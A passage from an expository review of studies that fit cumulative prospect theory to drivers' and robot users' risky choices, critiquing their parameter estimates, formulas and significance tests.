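Ignoring a moving reference point can lead to a large error. Suppose the commuter compares with the old 8:40 train for the first 50 days of driving and with the new 9:00 train for the next 50. With λ at 2.25 and η at 0.2, they take the highway on 71 percent of days in the first period and 48 percent in the second, or about 60 percent overall. An analyst who fixes x0 at 8:50, halfway between the two, and holds the other parameters at their true values will estimate λ at 0.76. This implies that the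 commuter gives losses less weight than gains, although they actually give losses more than twice as much.

Comparing the first 50 days with the last 50 would show a drop in highway use, but the drop could come from either a new reference point or a change in the reward, such as a new dislike of highway driving. To tell which, the analyst could check whether the commuter also chooses differently between a reliable and an unreliable train. A new reference point should change that choice, while a dislike of highway driving should affect only trips that use the highway.

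## What has been learned from real drivers?

Recorded traffic is attractive for fitting cumulative prospect theory (CPT) because it contains thousands of risky choices that people made in their own cars. But the recordings contain only positions and speeds, so the analyst has to infer what each driver wanted and assume what odds the driver saw. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) did both for drivers merging into a roundabout.

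### Three stages

The recordings show a roundabout entrance with no stop sign. A driver arriving there can either pass, by merging ahead of a car already in the roundabout, or yield, by merging behind it. The model treats yielding as certain to succeed and passing as a gamble, because the other car may keep its speed and force the merging driver to brake.

In the first stage, Sun and colleagues use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward function from trajectories in which the driver did not have to decide whether to pass or yield. The reward is a weighted sum of four features: how close the car's speed is to that of the traffic, how gently the car accelerates, how smoothly its acceleration changes, and how far away the other car is.

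The second stage uses these weights to compute the reward of the best trajectory for each possible outcome. If the other car yields, the merging driver can proceed as if the road were empty. If it doesn't, the trajectory begins as a pass and ends in braking, which starts as late as the limits on deceleration allow. If the merging driver yields, the trajectory has to stay behind the entry line. The probability that the other car yields comes from a formula that nobody fitted to data:

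p = 1 / (1 + exp(T₁ − T₂)).

T₁ and T₂ are the times to collision, the seconds that the merging car and the other car would each need to reach the crossing point at their current speeds. The value of p is 0.73 if the merging car would arrive one second earlier than the other car, and 0.88 if it would arrive two seconds earlier.

The third stage fits α and γ to the recorded decisions by logistic regression, with

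P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(CPT(yield) − CPT(pass))).

The estimates were α = 0.9827 and γ = 0.6742. The medians of Tversky and Kahneman's students were 0.88 and 0.61.

When the reward is free to vary, any CPT parameters can explain behavior in a single environment. Working in this order avoids that problem because the reward is fixed by the third stage. But the method assumes that drivers care about the same things in the same proportions whether or not they face a decision. It also assumes that they decide as precisely as they steer, because the third stage has no choice precision (η) of its own. If drivers are less consistent when they decide, the fit can compensate by lowering α. For example, an α of 0.9827 shrinks the difference between rewards of 30 and 10 from 20 to 18.7, which has much the same effect as a 7 percent drop in precision.

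### How well did the model predict?

Sun and colleagues cut their data, 67 pairs of trajectories, into 2,680 one-second frames. The CPT model predicted 95.45 percent of decisions correctly. A simple rule, which uses the formula for p directly as the probability that the merging driver passes, got 81.82 percent right.

A small neural network reached 97 percent when the researchers shuffled all the frames and tested it on a fifth of them. When they held out whole pairs of trajectories, it reached only 65 percent. Each pair supplied 40 frames on average, so after shuffling, a typical test frame had about 31 frames from the same encounter in the training set, and the network could do well by recognizing the encounter. The 65 percent better indicates how it would handle new drivers, and it supports the claim that a network needs more data than this.

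The comparison between the CPT model and the simple rule is less certain. Their success rates exactly match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, although the paper doesn't report the size of the test set. If it was 22, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 77 to almost 100 percent for CPT and from 60 to 95 percent for the rule, so a difference of three predictions is weak evidence that the CPT model is better.

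Even a reliable difference would not show that prospect theory caused it. The simple rule has no reward function, so the improvement could come from the reward function learned through IRL. Sun and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, with the same model when α and γ are set to 1, which represents a driver who maximizes expected reward.

A driver who maximizes expected reward and one with a γ of 0.6742 would often behave the same way. Suppose passing is worth 30 if the other car yields and 10 if it doesn't, and yielding is worth 22. The first driver passes with a lead of more than 0.4 seconds, while the second needs about 1.0 seconds. Only encounters with leads between these two values distinguish the models, and 67 pairs may not include many of them.

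### What do α and γ measure here?

Sun and colleagues do not estimate loss aversion (λ), because they set the reference point at a reward of zero and treat every outcome as a gain. Being forced to brake is a smaller gain, so λ, β and δ do not enter the formula for passing. The value function is also almost a straight line, since doubling a reward multiplies its value by 1.98. This driver therefore differs from one who maximizes expected reward almost entirely because of γ.

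The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) motivates CPT with the example of drivers who give too much weight to the small probability of a catastrophic collision, and it cites this model as an application. But the model doesn't include collisions, and its worst possible outcome is hard braking.

The estimate of γ also depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose drivers don't distort probabilities at all, but timing predicts the other car's behavior less well than the formula implies, and the true probability is

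p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2 + 0.62 (T₁ − T₂))).

An analyst who uses the original formula will then find probability weighting where there is none:

| Merging car would arrive | p in the original formula | The same p, weighted with γ = 0.6742 | p in the alternative formula, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds earlier | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 second earlier | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| at the same time | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
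| 1 second later | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 seconds later | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The last two columns agree to within half a percentage point for any gap of up to three seconds. A γ of 0.6742 is therefore what we would expect from drivers who don't distort probabilities if the formula's probabilities are somewhat too close to 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues take the estimate as confirmation that drivers overweight small probabilities, as people do in other domains. But the data can't distinguish overweighting from an error in the formula or, as in the insurance studies, from drivers' mistaken beliefs.

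Other work on recorded traffic gives reasons to doubt the formula. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) analyzed a merge from the same collection of recordings, INTERACTION, and found that drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to those without it. The formula does not include right of way. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted a separate reward function to each of several highway drivers, making the usual assumption that people maximize reward noisily. They found that how accurate the resulting plans were depended on how well their model forecast the surrounding cars.

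Sun and colleagues fit one pair of values for α and γ to all drivers together and give no confidence intervals. Intervals would show how much the estimates could vary by chance, but not whether the assumed probabilities biased them.

### A reversed weight

The published formula for the value of passing has a mistake in it. If R₁ is the reward of passing when the other car yields and R₂ the reward when it doesn't, CPT requires

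CPT(pass) = w(p) v(R₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(R₂).

The paper swaps the two weights, so w(p), the weight of the other car yielding, multiplies the reward for the case in which it doesn't yield. With the earlier rewards of 30, 10 and 22 and a linear value function, a driver with a two-second lead should value passing at 24.8 and merge. The published formula gives 15.2, so the driver waits. If the driver is two seconds behind, the formula gives 26.2 instead of 13.8, so the driver pulls out in front of a car that probably won't yield.

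Adjusting γ can't repair this. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that γ has to exceed 0.279 for the weighting curve to rise throughout. With any rising curve, a higher chance that the other car yields makes passing look worse. The regression could at best flatten the curve. At γ = 0.3, the weight rises only from 0.14 to 0.25 between a two-second lag and a two-second lead, compared with 0.19 to 0.74 at the published estimate. A program that contained the mistake would therefore tend to estimate γ far below 0.67, unless differences in reward between encounters outweighed the effect.

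The moderate estimate and the high success rate suggest that the mistake is only in the text. The formula for the regression's loss has a similar error, since it scores every yield as if the driver had passed. A program that used it would favor passing regardless of what the drivers did. But the program may instead have combined the published formula with the probability that the other car does *not* yield. The good outcome would then have a weight of 1 − w(1 − p), which is 0.55 at even odds instead of 0.45, and the same γ would describe drivers who are slightly too optimistic at even odds, whereas the correct formula makes them slightly too pessimistic.

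### Loss aversion on the freeway

Older research does estimate a weight for losses. Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2014), in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, modeled drivers who follow another car and choose how hard to accelerate or brake. Speeding up counts as a gain and slowing down as a loss, and a separate term penalizes the risk of a crash. The model uses a modified version of prospect theory's value function but has no probability weighting.

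They fitted eight parameters per driver to trajectories from Interstate 80 in California, which cameras on a 30-story building had recorded in 2005. A genetic algorithm started from ten sets of parameters, combined and randomly altered them, and kept the ones that best reproduced the driver's speed. On average, drivers gave losses of speed about four times the weight of gains. But four was also the starting value:

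| Parameter | Starting value | Mean, 4:00–4:15 p.m. | Mean, 5:00–5:15 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of losses in speed | 4 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Weight of a crash | 100,000 | 97,077 | 97,556 |
| How far ahead drivers look (seconds) | 5 | 5.09 | 5.04 |
| Choice precision | 5 | 5.33 | 5.37 |

The search stopped as soon as the error fell to 15 percent or progress stalled, so it may often have ended near its starting point. Individual loss weights ranged from 0.2 to nearly 10, which could reflect real differences between drivers or a parameter that hardly affects the fit. Repeating the search from a starting value of 2 would help show which explanation is right. However, Hamdar and colleagues found that the most common values from one period predicted drivers in the other with an average error of about 30 percent, and they attribute much of that error to differences between drivers.

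The most recent estimates come from Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, published in August. They extracted 3,139 encounters between a driver on a freeway ramp and a driver on the main road from the Interstate 80 recordings and similar recordings from Los Angeles. In their model, the ramp driver merges or waits while the other driver accelerates, decelerates or does nothing, and each chooses the best response to the other. The model treats time saved as a gain and danger as a loss. It predicted 92 percent of the held-out encounters correctly, compared with 77 to 85 percent for three earlier game-theoretic models.

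Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers are moderately loss-averse. They tried weighting losses 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 times as heavily as gains, so they did not test a driver without loss aversion. For Los Angeles, a ratio of 1.25 gave the lowest average error, but 1.5 gave the most correct predictions in cross-validation.

There is a more serious problem in the formula itself. The weighting function multiplies the importance of gains by the same ratio that loss aversion applies to losses. The two effects cancel, and the payoff simplifies to

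c × [(φG)^α − L^α],

where G is the gain, L is the loss and φ is the underlying weight of gains relative to losses. The ratio affects only the factor c. If φ is the same for every strategy, then c is too, and the ratio has no influence on what either driver does. The differences in fit between the four ratios would then have to come from something else, perhaps the random starting points of the search. The model also has 27 other payoff parameters, which could account for much of its advantage over the earlier models.

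*Bridging the gap between micro-economics and micro-mobility* (2024) extends the car-following approach to pedestrians and cyclists, and suggests that the fitted parameters could measure safety. A dissertation deposited at George Washington University in December 2025, *From Risk-Taking Tendencies to Congestion and Collision Formation*, adds cars and fits the model to recordings from Washington and Amsterdam. Its simulations reproduced the spacing between road users with errors below 9 percent for pedestrians, cyclists and similar traffic, and 16 percent for motor vehicles. The model fits movement well, but its parameters can be used to measure safety only if they are also correct.

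Some driving studies set the prospect theory parameters by hand instead of estimating them. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), for example, sets both exponents to 0.88 and λ to 1 so that its simulated driver won't be too cautious.

Surveys give researchers more control over the risks. According to *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026), one study estimated the CPT parameters of travelers around Washington from 160 survey records. Kwon and colleagues asked people about a yellow light. *An Interactive survey to explore a driver's decisions* (Zheng, 2026) showed drivers videos of simulated merging traffic and offered them incentives to cooperate. The questions adapted to each driver's answers to find the guaranteed amount that the driver considered as good as the risky option.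 These answers are much more direct evidence about v and w than a trajectory is, but the drivers were only saying what they would do.

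## Do robots predict people better with prospect theory?

A robot that works near people has to predict what they will do next. Kwon and colleagues compared two models of human choice in four studies. One was based on cumulative prospect theory (CPT), and the other assumed that people choose noisily according to expected reward. The CPT model did better in all four studies, but only the last, on mazes, tested the models on choices that had not been used to fit them.

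In every study the robot was given the rewards and the probabilities, so only the demonstrator's way of choosing had to be estimated. The noisy expected-reward model has one free parameter, the choice precision (η). The CPT model has η and five others (α, β, λ, γ and δ).

### The yellow-light survey

Thirty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, imagined driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a 500-dollar ticket, while stopping would make them late and cost them a fee. If they accelerated, the chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 percent. Some questions stated this probability, and others described earlier drivers, for example that 19 of 380 had got a red light. Participants answered with and without an eight-second limit. In each of the eight combinations of probability, question format and time limit, 55 to 80 percent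 chose to stop, according to a later version by Kwon and colleagues.

When the light usually turned red, stopping was the better choice on average, and the two models were about equally accurate. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped. The simpler model could do no better than a coin toss here, as with the choice between a sure 100 dollars and the gamble for 130. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this limitation.

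The measure of accuracy was the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the distance between predicted and observed shares, so lower scores are better. If 70 percent of people stop, a prediction of 50 percent scores −2.5 and a prediction of 69 percent scores −8.4. The CPT model averaged −5.7, which corresponds to an error of about 4 percentage points at a true share of 70 percent. The noisy expected-reward model averaged −3.3, or about 13 points at the same share.

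The CPT model's error of 4 points is suspiciously small. With 30 people, a share of 70 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the model matched the shares more closely than the survey had measured them. It could do so because Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same shares they had fitted them to. Each condition offers two actions, so there is only one share to match, and the CPT model has six parameters to match it with.

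They also fitted the model separately at each risk level. The fitted curves implied that drivers exaggerated the chance of a red light when it was 5 percent but judged it almost correctly when it was 95 percent. If the parameters describe a person, one set should fit both risk levels. Fitting the model at one risk level and predicting drivers' choices at the other would have tested this.

In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95 percent and invented groups of increasingly aggressive drivers. The CPT model fitted these groups too. They conclude that its advantage comes from suboptimal behavior rather than from one kind of risk, but the result also shows that the model can fit many different patterns.

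Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured this flexibility directly. They fitted a three-parameter version of CPT to the average sure amount that people considered as good as each of 25 gambles. The model achieved 95 percent of the possible improvement over predicting the expected value. It also achieved an average of 71 percent on invented valuations, which were random except that a better gamble could not be worth less than a worse one. With only the two weighting parameters, the model achieved 91 percent on the real valuations and 51 percent on the invented ones. A robot with this smaller model would therefore provide a more convincing test.

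The survey can't measure loss aversion (λ) if every outcome is a loss or nothing. Suppose the late fee is 35 dollars and making the light costs nothing. Accelerating at a 5 percent risk of a ticket then costs 25 dollars on average, less than the fee. But with the 1992 medians, the driver treats the 5 percent risk as 11 percent and would accept a fee of up to 41 dollars to avoid it, so the driver stops. λ doesn't matter because it multiplies both options equally, and a change in η can cancel it.

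Kwon and colleagues rescale the decision weights to add up to 1, which changes this example. If the analyst groups the zero outcome with the gains, the 5 percent chance counts as 12.3 percent, and the driver would accept a fee of up to 46 dollars. In standard CPT, a zero outcome cannot affect the decision in this way.

### What the significance tests counted

Kwon and colleagues report that the overall difference in the survey was highly significant, with t(239) = −11.5. The 239 is the degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of paired observations, so the test used 240 pairs. These pairs aren't individual answers, even though 30 participants and eight conditions would give 240 of those, because a KL divergence describes a whole group and can't be calculated for one participant.

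The test in the online cup-stacking study counted samples of the model parameters rather than participants. The study had 50 participants, but the test has 29 degrees of freedom. Kwon and colleagues mention in a footnote that they drew 30 samples of the parameters, each a set of values drawn at random, with better-fitting values more likely to appear. Thirty samples in one condition give 29 degrees of freedom, and thirty in each of eight conditions give 239.

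The t-tests on model accuracy therefore compare parameter samples rather than people. Using 3,000 samples instead of 30 would have made the t-values about ten times as large without any new responses from people. The tests show that the two models fit these particular shares differently, but not that the difference would recur with other people.

### Choosing between two towers

In the second study, 50 people chose which of two towers to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time and then earned nothing. Participants learned the odds from videos in which one of five unstable towers stayed up.

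The unstable tower earns 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower, yet 84 percent of participants preferred the stable one. The CPT model scored −8.7, and the noisy expected-reward model scored −1.3, almost exactly what a coin toss would score.

A test that counts people still rejects the simpler model. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, the probability of at least 42 out of 50 choosing the stable tower would be less than one in a million. CPT's extra flexibility is not enough to explain its better fit either. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) measures a model's flexibility by finding the highest probability the model can give to each possible result of an experiment, then adding these probabilities up. The logarithm of the sum is a penalty on the model's fit, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual result. In one case in Cueva's simulations,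 this method picked the true model 99 percent of the time, while two standard criteria that count parameters picked it only 48 percent of the time. For the tower choice, CPT's penalty is only 0.6 larger than that of the noisy expected-reward model, while its fit is better by 12.7.

However, a model that records only that 84 percent of people build the stable tower has the same fit and penalty as CPT. The study shows that people don't maximize expected points, even noisily, but it doesn't show that they follow prospect theory. The median parameters from 1992 predict that most people would build the unstable tower. They give a 20 percent chance a weight of 0.26, so the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Parameters that match the choices therefore have to differ from those of the typical student in 1992.

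Many combinations of parameters reproduce the 84 percent exactly, and each row of this table gives one. The last column shows what those parameters predict if the unstable tower stays up 40 percent of the time instead of 20.

| α | γ | η | Stable tower, original task | Stable tower, improved odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 84% | 56% |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.85 | 84% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 84% | 79% |

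Any row of the table predicts people's choices well in the original task, so a robot with data from only that task cannot determine which row will still predict well when the odds change. The table omits loss aversion because people cannot lose points with either tower.

The assumption that points are the whole reward also matters. If a builder dislikes seeing a tower collapse as much as losing 1.25 points, the two towers are equally good on average, and any stronger dislike makes the stable one better. A noisy expected-reward model that includes this dislike could also fit the 84 percent without prospect theory.

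### Working with the robot arm

In the third study, ten members of the Stanford community built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that used the CPT model and one with a robot that used the noisy expected-reward model. Kwon and colleagues balanced the order. People chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The robot using the noisy expected-reward model predicted that they would choose the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted and then had to start again.

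People finished sooner with the CPT robot (t(9) = 2.89), and the arm traveled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). These tests treat each person as one data point. Kwon and colleagues report both differences as significant at the 5 percent level, but the difference in distance is significant only in a one-sided test. Its two-sided p-value is about 0.052. They seem to have used two-sided tests elsewhere, since they describe participants' preference for the CPT robot as marginal (t(9) = 2.09, p < 0.07). Participants also rated their work with the CPT robot as more efficient, but the differences in enjoyment and in how well the robot seemed to understand them were not significant.

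The study shows that a correct prediction helps a robot stay out of its partner's way, and the result for completion time is fairly good evidence of that, even from ten people. But a robot programmed always to expect the stable tower would have reached for the same cup. To show that prospect theory itself is useful, the experiment would have needed several pairs of towers, with people preferring the risky tower in some and the safe one in others.

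### Predicting choices in a new maze

The maze study came closer to this. Seventeen people played two games, each on a maze with two possible sets of rewards. Players could see both sets and knew that the first applied with 95 percent probability and the second with 5 percent. They had two minutes to choose a route. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and then computed the probability each model assigned to that person's route through the other.

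CPT predicted the new routes better overall (p < 0.05) in a test that compared the two models person by person. Its extra parameters gave it no automatic advantage here, because a model that fits the quirks of the first maze tends to do worse on the second. This is the strongest evidence in the four studies that prospect theory improves prediction, but it is modest, since it comes from 17 people and one new maze.

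The choices also fit the theory. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people tried for 25 points with a probability of 5 percent instead of taking a certain 2, although the gamble is worth only 1.25 on average. In another choice, 15 took a nearly certain 0.9 rather than a route that gave 1.6 with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise lost 8.4, which averages 1.1. Most people therefore took a risk for an unlikely gain but avoided one with an unlikely loss. CPT with the 1992 median parameters predicts both majority choices. The first gamble has a CPT value of 2.24, against 1.84 for the certain 2 points, and the second has a value of −0.43, against 0.92 for the safer option. The noisy expected-reward model predicts neither majority choice.

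Kwon and colleagues' model is a hybrid of the forms of CPT used for decisions over many steps. They first calculated state values for someone who maximizes expected reward, then applied CPT to the gamble over the next state. Their demonstrator is therefore biased about the immediate move but expects to be unbiased afterwards. In the step-by-step form, CPT would also affect the later state values.

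The study could predict people better without recovering each person's parameters. It estimated six parameters from one route, which contains few risky choices. For each person, Kwon and colleagues averaged the sampled parameter values. When the route provides little evidence about a parameter, that average depends mostly on the range of values considered plausible beforehand. Any curve that overweights small probabilities would have helped in the second maze. Swapping the fitted parameters between participants would show whether the gain came from individual differences or from that general shape.

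### Physical contact with a robot

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, collected far more choices per person. In their pilot study, ten people held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target 25 centimeters away. On each trial, the robot either moved the handle toward the target or pushed it to the left. Participants could relax and rely on the robot's help, or press to the right beforehand to compensate for a push. Compensating took effort, because Lin and colleagues had set the push to 80 percent of the force each person could comfortably hold for three seconds.

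A screen displayed the probability of a push, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Everyone completed two blocks at each probability, and each block lasted until the person reached the target ten times.

Lin and colleagues assigned a value V to success, −G to failure and a cost C to compensating. They fixed V and G at 1, which gives

P(compensate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η [2w(p) − C])),

where p is the probability of a push. For the weighting function they used a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec,

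w(p) = exp(−b (−ln p)^a),

in which a controls the curvature and b the height of the curve. (They call these α and β, and use λ for the choice precision.) The number 2 in the choice rule is V + G. Only this sum enters, so choices cannot show whether someone cares more about succeeding or about not failing. Fixing V and G therefore sets the scale and removes loss aversion from the model. Lin and colleagues nevertheless attribute some participants' frequent compensation at high probabilities to strong loss aversion, which their model can't measure. Their derivation also requires the weights of the two robot actions to add up to 1, which is generally not true of Prelec's formula.

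That left a, b, C and η to estimate for each person from five compensation rates. Lin and colleagues restricted each parameter to a fixed range to keep the fitting stable. Many estimates were at the edge of their range, including C for five people and b for six. Different starting values also led to very different estimates of a and b.

The clearest finding was that five participants almost always compensated, whatever the screen displayed, while the other five compensated more often as a push became more likely. All five in the first group had a fitted C of 0.01, the lowest value allowed. One possible reason is that effort hardly bothered them, but a strong dislike of failing would produce the same estimate, because in the model effort matters only relative to what is at stake. One participant gave a third reason: "I trust myself more than the robot."

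Estimates for the second group are more informative but still don't determine how people perceive probabilities. The following table uses the published parameters to compare two of these participants.

| Chance of a push | Weight, participant 2 | Weight, participant 3 | Predicted compensation, participant 2 | Predicted compensation, participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 12% | 6% |
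| 30% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 45% | 42% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 68% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |

According to the fit, participant 2 almost ignores a 10 percent chance, while participant 3 treats it as 33 percent. But their predicted behavior is similar because the other parameters compensate. The predictions for the two differ by at most 12 percentage points, and with 20 trials per person at each probability, the sampling error of such a gap is about 11 points. A two-parameter logistic regression with no theory of how people perceive probabilities fitted the participants about as well.

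Lin and colleagues also report that people underestimated a 10 percent chance of a push and overestimated a 90 percent chance. Their evidence is that people compensated on fewer than 10 percent of trials in the first case and more than 90 percent in the second. But how often someone compensates doesn't measure how likely they think a push is. With C at 1, η at 4 and no distortion, a person would compensate 4 percent of the time at the lower probability and 96 percent at the higher one. Underestimating low probabilities and overestimating high ones would also be the reverse of what Tversky and Kahneman found.

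Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish CPT as the right model. They suggest mixing the probabilities from trial to trial, since participants learned during the blocks and some relied on what had just happened. Varying the reward for reaching the target would also help, because effort would matter less when the reward was larger, while the weighting curve should stay the same.

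Because the two groups differ, a robot with one average model would also mispredict many of its partners. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) developed an agent that instead infers its partner's attitude to risk as they work together. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, but Smith and Zhang tested it only with simulated partners.

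## Have the reward and the prospect-theory parameters been learned together?

Two studies have fitted a reward function and the parameters of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) at the same time. Both were done only in simulation, and neither shows that fitting recovers all the parameters correctly. The study of drivers at the roundabout instead learned the reward first and then held it fixed.

### Two agents leaving a room

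Tian and colleagues simulated two agents that have to leave a room through different doors without hitting obstacles or each other. At every step, each agent moves one square or stays where it is. Moves always succeed, so each agent is uncertain only about what the other will do.

The agents reason about each other to a limited depth. A level-0 agent makes room for whatever move the other is planning. A level-1 agent assumes the other is level-0, and a level-2 agent assumes the other is level-1. Tian and colleagues stop at level 2 because psychologists have found that most people reason no further. Without prospect theory, two level-1 agents often collide, since each expects the other to give way. Two level-2 agents both hang back, and a mixed pair does best.

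Each agent then applies CPT at each step to the gamble over the other's moves. With γ at 0.5, an agent treats a 90 percent chance that the other will yield as 59 percent, and a 10 percent chance as 20 percent. Level-1 agents therefore become more careful and reach the doors more often, while level-2 agents become bolder and collide more. Because γ changes behavior in this way, an analyst may be able to infer it from behavior.

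The inverse method estimates 25 reward weights and a value of γ for each agent. The agents' levels are also unknown, so the method keeps a probability for each level and updates it after every move. Suppose levels 1 and 2 are equally likely at first, and the agent makes a move that a level-1 agent would choose with probability 0.6 and a level-2 agent with probability 0.2. The probability of level 1 then rises to 0.75. The method averages the likelihood of the recorded moves over the levels, adjusts the weights and γ in the direction that raises this average fastest, and repeats.

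### Why every reward had to be at least 1

For each guess of the parameters, the method finds the state values by updating them repeatedly. Tian and colleagues prove that the updates converge if no reward is below 1. The proof relies on the slope of the value function, α x^(α − 1). With α at 0.7, the slope is at most 0.7 when the amount x is at least 1, so each update shrinks an error in the state values to at most 0.7 × d of its size, where d is the discount factor. Close to zero, the slope is much steeper and the error could grow. Ratliff and Mazumdar smoothed the function there, whereas Tian and colleagues keep every amount well above zero, their reference point.

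Their proof for the gradient needs a stricter condition:

R_max × α × d / R_min^(2 − α) < 1,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. If the smallest reward is 1 and d is 0.9, for example, no reward can reach 1.59. Tian and colleagues also fix the choice precision (η) at 1. At these values, the best possible action is at most 1.66 times as likely as the worst, so the guarantee would cover only agents that choose very erratically. A lower discount factor relaxes the limit, and the algorithm may also work where the proof doesn't apply.

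Fixing η is harmless if the demonstrator maximizes expected reward, because the scale of the rewards can compensate for it. With a curved value function at every step, the scale of the rewards can no longer compensate, so setting η = 1 is an assumption about the demonstrator.

### How well did the fit recover the reward?

Tian and colleagues generated 100 pairs of trajectories from their model, with γ at 0.5, α at 0.7 and a mixture of levels. They compared the learned rewards with the true ones and averaged the results over 25 trials. The baseline was an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method, which assumes decisions are based on expected reward.

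| Correlation with the true reward | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, full model | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| Linear, baseline | 0.615 | 0.462 |
| Rank, full model | 0.824 | 0.763 |
| Rank, baseline | 0.529 | 0.471 |

(The paper gives the baseline's average rank correlation as 0.371, which must be a mistake, since the two entries average 0.500.) The method identified one agent's level correctly in 86 percent of cases and the other's in 92 percent. Guessing between two levels would be right about half the time. Tian and colleagues conclude that the method also recovered γ effectively.

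This does not contradict the proof that one environment cannot separate the reward from the CPT parameters, because in the proof the reward for each state and action can take any value. Here, 25 weights determine the navigation rewards, and a collision always gives a reward of exactly 1. If each weight belongs to one square, the agents can occupy 600 combinations of squares, and an agent's choices in all of them have to fit the same 25 weights and the same γ.

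But Tian and colleagues learned only one prospect-theory parameter, γ, and held α at its true value. Every reward was positive, so even a collision counted as a gain and there was no loss aversion (λ) to estimate. Knowing α made the problem easier, because the effect of α in the step-by-step form resembles impatience. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, with d at 0.9 and α at 0.7, a little extra reward at the next step counts only 0.46 times as much as the same amount now.

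The demonstrations also came from the model that Tian and colleagues fitted, so the test shows that the search works when the model is right but cannot show that people behave according to the model.

The comparison with the baseline also doesn't isolate the benefit of CPT. The baseline had no reasoning levels, learned each agent's reward separately, and took the other agent's actual path as known in advance, which removes the gamble. A fairer baseline would have kept the levels and set α and γ to 1. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, by the same three researchers, kept the levels but dropped prospect theory. Its method explained real drivers' behavior better than one that assigned leader and follower roles beforehand. Some of the improvement in the simulated room therefore probably came from the levels.

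### Learning from preferences

In July 2026, Tung and colleagues reported a learner that estimates all the main CPT parameters, including λ, together with five reward weights. It learns from preferences rather than demonstrations. A simulated user compares two actions that a robot could take among pedestrians, such as slowing down or turning left, and picks one according to the noisy choice rule. Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times in each scene, so every action is a gamble over 50 outcomes.

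The reward and the prospect-theory parameters are easier to learn together from preferences than from demonstrations. Each comparison is a single choice between two gambles, so the analyst doesn't have to model how the user plans ahead or decide whether to apply cumulative prospect theory to the whole return or at each step. The analyst can also choose which pairs to show. A method that works with comparisons may therefore still fail with demonstrations.

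There were three kinds of simulated user. One maximized expected utility, one had the 1992 median parameters, and one had a "strong" profile with λ at 3, both exponents at 0.8 and both weighting parameters at 0.5. (The second user isn't quite the typical student of 1992, because Tung and colleagues put the numbers into Prelec's weighting formula. A 95 percent chance of a gain then has a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.79.)

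Tung and colleagues measured regret, the value that the user loses when the learned model picks the action. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the regret of an expected-utility learner stayed higher. For the expected-utility user, the expected-utility learner did better. The CPT model includes expected utility as a special case, so it could have matched that learner with the right parameters. Tung and colleagues attribute the difference to the CPT model's unnecessary flexibility, which can increase the amount of data it needs.

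Regret can be high even when the learned reward is perfect, so the simpler learner's higher regret doesn't show that it learned the wrong reward. Suppose a cautious action has a certain reward of 0.12, while a fast one has a reward of 0.20 with probability 0.95 and −0.25 with probability 0.05. The fast action has the higher average reward, 0.178, but the user with the 1992 parameters prefers the cautious one, valuing it at 0.155 and the fast one at 0.127. A learner with the exact reward weights that assumed expected utility would choose the fast action, and its regret would be 0.028. A direct test would compare the fitted reward weights and CPT parameters with the true ones, but Tung and colleagues don't report one.

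Tung and colleagues used only simulated users and leave a study with people to future work. One comparison between two actions involves 100 possible outcomes, so people, unlike the simulated users, would need a summary, and the summary could affect how they perceive the risks.

Other recent work does not estimate the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action from demonstrations. Their learner can give extra weight to bad outcomes, but the analyst sets that weight before each run. In most of their experiments, the learner maximizes the average of the worst 5 percent of returns.

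### When a bias reveals more about the reward

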